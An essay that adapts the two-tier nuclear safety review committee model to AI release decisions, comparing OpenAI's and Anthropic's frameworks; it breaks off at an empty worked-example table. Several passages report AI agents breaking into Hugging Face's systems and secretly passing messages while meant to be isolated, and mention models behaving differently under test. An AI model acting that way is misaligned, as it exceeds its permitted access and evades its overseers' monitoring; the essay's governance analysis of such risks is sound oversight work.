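# Adapting nuclear safety review committees to AI model release decisions

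## How nuclear safety review committees work

A nuclear safety review committee is a standing group of specialists inside a company that runs nuclear power plants. It examines decisions that affect reactor safety and advises the managers who make them. American plants have usually had two of these committees. One belongs to the plant, meets at least once a month, and reviews proposed changes before anyone makes them. The other is further removed from the plant, meets at least twice a year, and reviews how the plant has been running.

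Companies that develop the most capable AI models face a similar decision whenever they release a model or change one already in use. In the United States they don't need a licence to do either. The nuclear committees, which have more than fifty years of written rules, are a precedent for a company reviewing its own dangerous decisions. But those rules developed in an industry where plants change slowly and a regulator can shut them down.

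### Who answers for a plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors in the United States. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can amend or withdraw it. Each licence includes technical specifications, which limit how staff may operate the reactor, list the safety equipment that must be in working order, and set schedules for testing it. To change them, the company must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment.

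According to the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2019, legally binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, orders and licences, and the technical specifications are part of the licence. The report also says that the licence holder has primary responsibility for safety. The NRC inspects plants and must approve some changes, but it does not run the plants. The company must satisfy itself every day that its plant is safe, partly through its review committees.

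Three managers matter for what follows. Their titles vary slightly between companies; these come from the *Corporate Statement of Quality Assurance Policy* at the start of Revision 7 of the quality assurance report of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, which ran Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and other plants. The plant general manager (plant manager for short) is responsible for operating and maintaining the plant, and for referring matters to independent reviewers in good time. The site vice president is responsible for nuclear safety at the whole site and for compliance with the licence, and oversees the plant manager and the engineering department. The chief nuclear officer is the senior executive responsible for all of the company's nuclear stations.

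The regulator deals with the same people. In June 2025, the NRC finished an inspection at Nine Mile Point, a plant in New York State, and its inspectors discussed the results with the site vice president. The NRC addressed its report, *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2025), to the chief nuclear officer of Constellation, which now runs the plant.

### Two tiers of review

Independent reviewers at Constellation Energy Nuclear Group were to verify that staff ran the plant according to the licence and the company's own rules, and to review significant changes, tests and procedures while these were still proposals. They were also to make sure that someone promptly investigated and corrected any event serious enough to report to the NRC, and to "detect trends that may not be apparent to a day-to-day observer". The company had two review committees. One could hardly have done all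 of this, since judging a proposed change takes people who know the plant well and can meet at short notice, while spotting a slow trend takes people who are not there every day.

The onsite committee, whose formal name is the Plant Operations Review Committee, advises the plant manager on all matters related to nuclear safety. The plant manager appoints its members in writing. It meets at least once per calendar month, and otherwise whenever its chair or a vice chair convenes it. Much of its work concerns things that have not happened yet. It reviews:

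- tests and experiments that affect nuclear safety;
- changes to systems or equipment that affect nuclear safety;
- procedures and programs that the technical specifications require, and changes to them where a first check shows that federal rules call for a fuller evaluation;
- changes to the technical specifications or the licence, before the company sends them to the NRC;
- changes that would weaken the commitments in the company's quality assurance program;
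- any other procedure or program that the plant manager thinks affects nuclear safety.

The committee also investigates every violation of the technical specifications and sends a report, with recommendations to prevent a repetition, to the plant manager, the site vice president, the chief nuclear officer and the chair of the offsite board. It reviews reportable events, which are those that federal regulations require a plant to report to the NRC. It also reviews reactor operations for potential hazards, even when no particular proposal or mishap has prompted a review. Both the plant manager and the chair of the offsite board can ask it for a special investigation. The chair, who is outside the plant's chain of command, can therefore have the committee investigate a question that the plant manager has not raised.

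The offsite board, formally the Nuclear Safety Review Board, is meant to include reviewers who are "free from the pressures of plant operations", as Constellation Energy Nuclear Group puts it. Plant staff may hold only a minority of its seats. The board meets at least once every six months and advises the chief nuclear officer, who is about three levels above the engineers whose work it reviews. The company had to have the board working at least a year before fuel was first loaded into a new plant's reactor.

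An idle plant sells no electricity, and the onsite committee's members work for the organisation that has to restart it. Even scrupulous members may come to share its sense of what is urgent. Most of the board's members do not work under this schedule pressure. The board ensures that qualified people carry out periodic reviews and audits. It reviews investigations of past events and the resulting recommendations, and checks whether managers have responded adequately to declining performance measures. At least every two years, it also reviews each site's quality assurance program through an audit or equivalent. The board can delegate work to subcommittees that report back to it, and its chair can bring in consultants.

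A board that meets twice a year can notice the combined effect of a long run of approvals that were each reasonable on their own. It meets too rarely to clear the many individual changes a plant makes.

### One change, from the engineer's desk to the plant manager

Suppose an engineer at such a plant wants to replace a pump in the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water to the reactor if the normal coolant escapes. The manufacturer no longer supplies parts for the old pump, and the new model has a different motor.

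Before any committee is involved, federal regulations require a person or group other than the original designer to check the design and calculations. The checker may work for the same organisation as the designer, according to the regulation's 1981 text, which accompanies a copy of the NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978). The check can be a design review, a second calculation using an alternative or simplified method, or a suitable test program. If the plant relies on a test to verify a particular feature, the test must include testing a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Changes to an existing design need controls comparable to those for the original.

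The next step is screening, a short check of whether the change needs a full written evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59, the federal rule on what a company may alter at a licensed plant without NRC approval. If it does, staff write the evaluation. The pump change goes to the onsite committee regardless of the screening result, because the committee reviews every change to equipment that affects nuclear safety.

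The committee must now decide whether the change is sound and whether the company may go ahead by itself. Its members come from different parts of the plant and might well have different concerns, such as how the operators will manage while the old pump is out, whether the maintenance crew can look after the new motor, and whether the emergency electricity supply can start it. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group required the committee to record its decision on the second question in writing or in the meeting minutes.

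The company must apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC to approve it before making the change in either of two cases. The first is that the new pump does not fit the existing technical specifications, for instance because it needs a different form of a test they prescribe. The second is that the evaluation shows the change goes beyond what 10 CFR 50.59 lets a company do alone, which broadly means that it would make an accident or a failure more likely, or worse, than the NRC accepted when it licensed the plant.

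The onsite committee reviews the application before the company submits it to the NRC. The industry's 1976 standard had called for an independent review of licence changes before they took effect. The NRC's 1978 guide moved that review earlier, to before the company applies.

If the change needs no amendment, the decision stays at the plant. The committee records in its minutes whether it recommends approval or disapproval, and the plant manager decides, referring anything that requires higher authority to the site vice president. If the committee and the manager disagree, the committee must notify the site vice president and the chair of the offsite board in writing within 24 hours. Operating staff then determine when they can take the old pump out of service and for how long, since the plant has less protection while one part of a duplicated safety system is unavailable. After the mechanics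 finish, operators run the new pump and document that it works.

The offsite board has not been involved so far, and its duties do not require it to consider the pump in advance. Its chair receives a copy of the onsite committee's minutes. The board may come across the pump months later in audit findings or as part of a pattern of troublesome replacements. If the pump fails in a way that the company must report to the NRC, the onsite committee evaluates the root cause, and the board then reviews the investigation.

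Both committees are advisory. Neither operates the plant, and in this scheme neither gives final approval for the pump. The quality assurance department, which reports to the chief nuclear officer and has no stake in cost or schedule, does have the authority to suspend unsatisfactory work. Keeping the committees advisory makes one identifiable manager answerable for each decision and prevents that manager from later blaming a committee. The drawback is that the manager can ignore the advice. American practice has varied. Licence pages from an older station, filed with the same copy of the 1978 NRC guide, required the onsite committee to review and approve operating procedures, and changes to them, before staff put them into use. Anyone who cites the nuclear model for AI should therefore check whether they mean a committee that advises or one with the stronger power to approve.

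### Where the rules came from

The first rules of this sort were in the plants' licences. According to the foreword of the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), the administrative controls section of plants' technical specifications already contained many of the provisions later called quality assurance. Work on an industry standard for such controls started in 1969. Most members of the subcommittee that drafted it had run power reactors. The American National Standards Institute published the standard as ANSI N18.7 in 1972 and published a much revised version in 1976.

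The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1972) was issued that November as Safety Guide 33, when the agency was still part of the Atomic Energy Commission. It endorsed a draft of N18.7 and a second standard on quality assurance. Users found the two standards confusing together, so the 1976 edition of N18.7 put everything in one document. That edition dealt separately with independent review and review by the plant's own organisation, the same division as between the board and the committee. The NRC endorsed it in February 1978 in Regulatory Guide 1.33, Revision 2, but wanted companies to treat most of the standard's recommendations about onsite reviews as requirements.

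A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way of meeting the regulations, and a company may propose another. The committee provisions became binding when they were added to a plant's licence, usually as section 6.5 of the technical specifications, "Review and Audit". The NRC's *Administrative Controls* for the South Texas plant, as they stood in 1992, and its *Administrative Controls* for Limerick in Pennsylvania describe the onsite committee in nearly identical words. The committee advises the plant manager on all matters related to nuclear safety and meets at least once per calendar month. Many plants later moved their committee rules to quality assurance reports, and Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's report kept this wording almost unchanged.

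The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed these arrangements less than one might expect. The American Nuclear Society revised the standard to include the accident's administrative lessons, but the NRC never endorsed the revised edition of 1982 or those of 1988, 1994 and 2006. Plants kept using the 1976 text, in many cases with variations that the NRC had approved individually. The NRC did not endorse a newer edition until June 2013, when its *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (2013) endorsed the 2012 edition. The new guide was voluntary, and existing plants could stay with the 1978 version of the guide as long as the basis of their licences did not change.

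### A recent program

One of the newest programs of this kind covers the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which Constellation is bringing back into service as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation's *Restoration Quality Assurance Program* (2024), signed that October, covers the work until the plant moves to NRC-approved operating technical specifications.

The onsite committee keeps its name, still reports to the plant manager, and still advises on nuclear safety. As in the pump example, it must ensure that activities at the plant are safe and that they do not need the NRC's approval first. Constellation has added a rule on conflicts of interest that the older company's appendix on review committees lacks. Members must put safety ahead of cost and schedule. If a voting member is directly responsible for preparing an item or for its technical review, and a conflict is likely,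 another voting member without that conflict takes their place. The committee's work also covers revisions to the plant's risk model, which calculates how likely various accidents are.

Constellation's description of its tiers of safety oversight for Crane lists the onsite committee and routine activities, such as monitoring system performance and reviewing operating experience, but no offsite board. Instead, a corporate manager responsible for licensing must ensure that each of the company's sites has an independent review of safe operation at least once a year. This doesn't show that Constellation has given up its boards, because Crane is still being restored and a separate quality assurance report governs the company's operating reactors. It does suggest that an organisation can keep periodic outside reviews without a standing board, though it then relies on one manager to arrange them.

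A company that wanted a release review committee, a standing body that reviews AI models and changes to them before they go into use, would have to decide which parts of this arrangement to copy. Five parts matter most. The first is expertise and quorum, which means that the members together understand the whole system and cannot act unless a minimum number of them attend. The second is outside members, who do not depend on the schedule of the work they review. The third is review triggers, written conditions that require staff to bring a matter to the committee whether or not they think it needs review. The fourth is inspectable records, which let someone who was not in the room find out what the committee knew and advised. The fifth is reporting above line management, the managers directly in charge of the work, so that reviewers can take their concerns past the person they advise.

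## Who decides on model releases at AI developers now

A company that wants a release review committee can usually build on an existing process. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for dangerous abilities, and each has published some of its rules in a safety framework, a public policy that covers those abilities, the safeguards they require and who makes the decisions. OpenAI's rules are detailed enough to trace a release from the first test to the board of directors. Anthropic organises much of its review around a regular report on all its models, so it is harder to trace the decision on any one model. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, but this comparison covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

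### How a release moves through OpenAI

The fullest account of the decision chain is an appendix to the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three model abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

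For each of these, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold introduces a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

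Before OpenAI sells a new model to the public, its staff run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, perhaps with laboratory experiments or outside testers. It also weighs how sound the tests were, so a test score alone doesn't determine its decision.

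If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, present evidence that these work, and assess the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards fall short and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Constellation's rule for the onsite committee at Crane instead emphasizes that members must put safety ahead of cost and schedule.

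"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI has published no limit on who can be designated, so the designee could in principle be an executive who is also responsible for getting the product out. Leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without the group's participation, because, as OpenAI explains, the group has no power to "filibuster".

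The group does make the final decision on two narrower matters. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The second power is important because a committee that cannot decide which models it covers depends on others to bring it the borderline cases.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, a post that OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a recommendation may rest on one person's judgement after a divided discussion. OpenAI has published no rule on whether the chair must pass on the minority's view.

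### The directors above the chief executive

OpenAI also has a board committee that oversees safety decisions, the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent committee of the board. Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

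OpenAI's leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board would oversee launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, which divides the work a little differently, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from Leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Both accounts let the directors intervene, but neither requires their approval before a release. If the directors raise no objection, or learn of a problem too late, the chief executive's decision stands.

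How useful this power is depends on what the directors hear and when. A director who learns of a dispute a week before a launch can still delay it. After the launch, the board can order OpenAI to withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't undo what users have already done with it. If OpenAI has released the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), other people will have copies, so a reversal will achieve very little.

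### Which of OpenAI's rules are current

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as remaining "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the older one's appendix for details of who decides on a deployment.

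OpenAI's 2026 framework widens what the company has to assess. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of property damage or losses, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those for severe harm. It also adds the risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations during an election, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model that passes under the 2025 framework could therefore still raise a problem under the 2026 one.

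European law has also brought in a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee the risks there. OpenAI presents material changes to the 2026 framework both to them and to the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The published text doesn't specify what happens if the Irish directors object to a release that the chief executive in San Francisco has approved. Anyone designing a review committee for a company with several legal entities should settle early how to handle such objections, because the people legally responsible for a model may not be the ones who decide on its release.

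OpenAI has been rewriting the older framework since at least August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company told reporters that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cites early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

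As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten version of the framework, although it wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, placed Astra at that level under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered guidelines for training runs and mentioned that a framework to codify them was still in preparation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

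Practice also appears to be moving ahead of the published rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and another before public release. OpenAI writes that it "may" review its conclusions with the Safety Advisory Group, but under the 2025 framework the group reviews the relevant reports for every covered deployment.

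The weaker wording could mean that OpenAI now holds many more reviews than before and sends only some of them to the group, or that the group no longer sees every major release. The first seems more likely because OpenAI has not announced any change to the group's duties, but the public documents don't rule out the second. Until the new framework appears, the 2025 chain is the best description available, though it is provisional.

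The Safety Advisory Group works largely from reports that others write, so its reviews also depend on those people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the people who write the group's reports lose time, expertise or independence, the group could know less about a model even if its meetings don't change.

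### Anthropic's reports, officer and trustees

Anthropic's framework is called the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company completely rewrote it for version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Three more versions followed by the end of May, the last of them 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026).

The new policy centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months. Each report covers every model available to the public at the time. It also covers internally deployed models that Anthropic concludes pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. These always include any that do large-scale research on their own. In the report, Anthropic explains how dangerous the models could be, what it is doing about the danger, and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

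A report on all the models in use can reveal dangers that a review of one model would miss. Three models might each look acceptable alone while the company's growing reliance on all of them creates a risk that nobody assessed. But a report that comes out every few months cannot serve as the check before each release, so a company that copies this system also needs a rule for releases between reports. Anthropic has recognised the problem to some extent, and version 3.3 refines how it updates its assessment of an individual model between regular reports.

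The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive most closely tied to the policy and is responsible for making sure Anthropic carries it out. Under versions before 3.0, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decisions on deployment. Anthropic has since replaced that text, so it doesn't establish whether the same two people make those decisions today.

Above them are the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, both must give their approval when Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that its model adds to a world where other companies' models already exist.

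The special case follows from a change in the policy's reasoning. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has some merit, but a company under commercial pressure can almost always point to a rival that is doing worse, so it is sensible to take the question away from the executives who feel that pressure most.

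OpenAI allows a similar argument with different controls. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are more specific than a vote, but OpenAI does not name a special approver for this step.

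The trustees gained further powers in April 2026 with version 3.2. According to Anthropic, they can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, they must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. The approval power is probably the most important, because a company that picks its own reviewers can favour agreeable ones without interfering in their work. The power to request a review is still weaker than the power to stop a release.

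### The two companies against the nuclear features

The table compares both companies with the five parts of the nuclear arrangement that matter most for AI, using Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's rules as the nuclear example. "Not published" means neither of OpenAI's two frameworks contains the rule, although the company may well have one internally. "Not established" means the comparison makes no finding either way.

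| Feature | Nuclear example | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and quorum | Specialists from across the plant; the committee needs a minimum attendance to act | Leaders from different parts of the company; quorum not published | Not established |
| Outside members | Plant staff hold only a minority of seats on the offsite board | The Safety Advisory Group is internal and may seek outside opinions; directors oversee it | Trustees approve the choice of outside reviewers; outside members on an internal review body not established |
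| Review triggers | Changes, tests and procedures that affect nuclear safety | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by an existing Safeguards Report | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates on individual models in between |
| Inspectable records | Minutes record the committee's advice and go to the offsite board's chair | OpenAI documents reports, decisions and reasons; staff can request a summary; it publishes results for major deployments | Public Risk Reports with some redactions; minutes of internal reviews not established |
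| Reporting above line management | Written notice of a disagreement within 24 hours | Directors can demand reports; automatic notice of a disagreement not published | Regular briefings for the trustees and channels for staff to report breaches; automatic notice of a disagreement not established |

OpenAI's trigger for safety review is the closest to the nuclear model. Its framework sends a model to the Safety Advisory Group if it meets a written condition, whether or not the product team wants a review. Applying that condition requires someone to judge what is plausible, which is much more subjective than checking whether an engineer has proposed replacing a safety pump.

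OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning for each case, which an investigator would want after an accident. Anthropic's reports give the public an argument about overall risk that outsiders can criticise. Neither fully replaces minutes, which would show who attended, what they had read and who disagreed.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with the company as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as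 intended, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

These assessors will see far more than an ordinary outside tester. Depending on the task, they may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports sharp criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who argues that each assessor has a very narrow task, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Under the terms Apollo described, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

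OpenAI replies in the same report that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, but for now the assessors have defined research tasks, and their announced roles don't include a seat on the Safety Advisory Group. An outside member of a review committee would see the whole case for a release and could ask about anything that looked wrong, including matters nobody had been assigned to examine.

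### The nearest counterparts to the two nuclear committees

The Safety Advisory Group is the body most like an onsite committee. It reviews proposals in advance and advises one person, who remains answerable for the result. The chief executive appoints the people who review the chief executive's decisions, just as a plant manager appoints the onsite committee. This arrangement is acceptable at nuclear plants because other people find out when the manager and the committee disagree.

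OpenAI's published rules are weakest when the chief executive personally rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At a nuclear plant, the onsite committee had to report such a disagreement with the plant manager to the manager's superior and to the offsite board's chair. OpenAI has no manager above the chief executive to tell. Its directors can ask for the papers, but they would first need some reason to ask.

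Another difference is that Leadership can decide without the group, even when the group is ready to meet. OpenAI evidently wanted to stop reviewers from blocking a release by never finishing their work, which is a reasonable concern for a company that releases models often. A deadline would address that concern and keep the review compulsory.

The two bodies also differ in what they learn from failures. The onsite committee itself examines a plant's violations and reportable events. OpenAI says separate response teams investigate its safety incidents and look for the root cause, but neither framework requires them to send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group. The company promises to reconsider its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, but members who recommended a release still might not receive a formal account of what went wrong afterwards. They would then judge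 the next model with less experience than they should have.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the offsite board is its Safety and Security Committee. The committee is outside daily management, and its members have no product deadlines to meet. It is considerably stronger in one respect, because it belongs to a board that can overrule the chief executive, while the offsite board only advises the chief nuclear officer.

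OpenAI's committee of directors also differs in kind from the offsite board, which reviews technical work. Of the four directors whom OpenAI named in 2024, only Kolter ran an academic department in machine learning. The others had experience in business, security and law, which suits a committee of directors but doesn't equip it to check a disputed test result without help. If a company relied on such a committee alone, the members could stop a release but might not have enough expertise of their own to know when they should.

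At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the outside reviewers together most resemble the offsite board. The company writes a Risk Report on its models as a whole every three to six months, which is close to the board's schedule of at least two meetings a year. The trustees can bring in specialists on questions they lack the knowledge to judge, much as the board's chair can hire consultants. The resemblance is weaker on routine access to information. The board's chair automatically receives the onsite committee's minutes, while the trustees' published rights are to briefings prepared by the company and to outside reviews of the company's own Risk Report.

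OpenAI and Anthropic can also rewrite the rules that bind their reviewers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to Leadership, whose release decisions the framework governs. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and revised it three times within about three months of the February rewrite, though some of those revisions strengthened oversight. By contrast, when a nuclear plant's committee rules were part of its technical specifications, the company needed the NRC's approval to drop one.

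## Choosing members, expertise and quorum

The rules that a nuclear plant couldn't drop on its own covered who sat on the onsite committee, who could stand in for an absent member, and how many people had to attend. These rules matter because they determine how weak a meeting can be and still approve a change. If they are loose, a manager may be able to get a doubtful change approved without pressuring anyone, by holding the meeting while the person most likely to object is on holiday.

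### Who sits on the nuclear committees

The South Texas plant had unusually specific rules for its onsite committee. According to the licence pages in *Proposed Technical Specification 6.5.1.2* (1992), the committee had six members, all experienced staff at the level of manager or equivalent. They came from engineering, operations, chemistry, health physics (which protects people from radiation), quality assurance and maintenance. The plant manager appointed them in writing and chose one as chair, but could not choose the quality assurance member.

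Naming the disciplines stops a plant manager from filling the committee with people who all see the plant the same way. Six operations managers might agree that a change makes the control room's work easier without noticing that it will expose mechanics to more radiation. The quality assurance member is barred from running the committee, probably because quality assurance staff check whether everyone else has followed the rules, and one who also ran the committee would end up checking their own work.

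Constellation Energy Nuclear Group required at least five members on the onsite committee but didn't tie seats to disciplines. Its independent reviewers had to be competent, between them, in twelve areas: plant operations, nuclear engineering, chemistry, metallurgy, nondestructive testing (finding flaws in metal without damaging it), radiological safety, mechanical engineering, electrical engineering, instrumentation and control, administrative controls and quality assurance, training, and emergency planning. One person could cover several areas, and the company could hire consultants to fill gaps. Reviewers also had to meet an industry qualification standard and complete training for the role.

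A list of expertise that the committee must cover collectively is more flexible than six labelled seats, and harder to satisfy with a token appointment. However, it counts everyone on the roster, including members who are absent from a given review. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group relied on separate administrative controls to get the right expertise into each review.

The offsite board also had at least five members. The chief nuclear officer, who received the board's advice, appointed only the chair, and the chair appointed the other members. On a board of five, at most two members could belong to the plant's operating organisation.

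### The weakest meeting the rules allow

The minimum number of regular members at a lawful meeting depends on the quorum and on the rules for alternates, who are appointed in advance to sit for absent members. The last row of the table shows this number for a committee or board of the minimum size.

| | South Texas, onsite committee | Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, onsite committee | Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, offsite board |
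|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six | At least five | At least five |
| Quorum | Chair or the chair's alternate, plus three others | Chair or a vice chair, plus two others | A majority of regular members, including the chair or vice chair |
| Alternates | No more than two may vote | No more than a third of the voting membership | Only for legitimate absences |
| Weakest lawful meeting | Two regular members and two alternates | Two regular members and one alternate | Three regular members, one of them with line responsibility |

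At the South Texas plant, four people could decide what to recommend, and the chair didn't have to be one of them. No more than two could be alternates, which prevented four stand-ins from holding a valid meeting while every regular member was away. But the plant's rules didn't require alternates to share the absent member's specialty, so two people from operations could sit in for the chemist and the health physicist. A meeting with two alternates might therefore cover only the two disciplines its regular members brought.

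Constellation Energy Nuclear Group allowed a smaller quorum of three but had stricter rules for alternates. An alternate on the onsite committee had to meet the same minimum qualifications as a regular member and have the same area of expertise as the person they replaced. If a decision affected the whole site, the chair also had to make sure that the right people were represented, which could require more than three people.

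Alternates on the offsite board could serve only when a regular member had a legitimate reason to be absent. This rule prevents a chair who has seen the agenda from replacing a difficult member with a more agreeable one.

The board also had two separate limits on insiders. The membership rule limited how many members could come from the plant's own operating organisation, and the quorum rule limited how many of the members needed for a meeting could have line responsibility for running any of the company's reactors. A board of two managers from the plant under review and three who run the company's other plants would satisfy the membership rule, since only two of the five work at the plant, but it could never hold a lawful meeting, because all five run reactors. The quorum rule also covered people who had no stake in the particular decision but faced the same pressures in their own jobs.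 Similarly, the head of an AI company's coding product isn't responsible for its new chatbot, but may still be reluctant to support a delay that could set a precedent for the next coding release.

### Six kinds of expertise for a release review committee

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the twelve nuclear areas. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expected most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. That is reasonable for a body that advises on a company's general conduct, but "technical" is too broad for a committee that has to judge a particular model, because a company could meet a requirement for technical expertise with five people who all train models.

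The table gives a narrower proposed list. Its comparisons with the nuclear areas are loose and are meant to show what kind of question each person should ask.

| Area | What the member must be able to judge | Nearest nuclear area |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do | Nondestructive testing |
| Alignment | Whether the model has aims its developers did not intend, or behaves differently when it recognises a test | Nuclear engineering |
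| Security | Whether a thief could take the model, or the model could get out of its test environment | None of the twelve |
| Misuse safeguards | Whether filters and monitoring would stop a determined user | Instrumentation and control |
| Operations and incident response | How soon staff would notice trouble after release, and how quickly they could withdraw the model | Plant operations and emergency planning |
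| The affected domain, such as biology | Whether the model's help would make a difference to a real attacker | Radiological safety |

There is reason to have separate members for evaluation and alignment, even though both study test results, because they will tend to read the same result differently. If a model scores poorly on a test of hacking, an evaluation specialist will ask whether it had the right tools and enough time, while an alignment specialist will also ask whether it was trying to do well.

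People can miss an early warning because they don't recognise it, as happened in the months before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that in May a team at the company noticed AI agents passing messages to each other when they were supposed to be working in isolation, but didn't understand the significance. In late June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. A committee with both security and alignment members might not have heard about the messages or done any better. But the episode is a good argument for putting people who can interpret odd behaviour in regular contact with the people who run the systems.

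The specialist in the domain seat has to change with the danger under review. A biologist can judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen but will probably have little to add about attacks on a power grid. The company should keep a short list of domain specialists, vetted in advance, and assign them by subject. If it starts looking for a biologist only after the test results are in, it will be tempted to pick one who finds them reassuring. Schuett and colleagues suggested that a board could give an outside expert a vote on a single issue, which would suit this seat well.

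South Texas bars the quality assurance member from chairing its committee. Similarly, the head of evaluations shouldn't chair the release review committee, because one of the committee's main tasks is to decide whether the evaluations were any good. If the head of evaluations also wrote the report on the model, another evaluation specialist should take their seat for that meeting, much as Constellation's conflict rule requires at Crane.

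### A worked example with nine members

Suppose a developer sets up a committee of nine. Six members cover the areas in the table. The other three are a chair who is not responsible for delivering a product, the head of model training, and a safety engineer from another industry. The biologist and the safety engineer come from outside the company. A meeting needs at least five voters, including the chair, and no more than two of the voters may have line responsibility for the model or its safeguards. The numbers are illustrative, but two is the most that would still be a minority in a meeting of five.

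Three members, the heads of training, operations and misuse safeguards, have line responsibility. The head of misuse safeguards is included, though most people would see that as a safety role, because the committee has to decide whether the safeguards this member's team built are strong enough.

| Seat | Line responsibility | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
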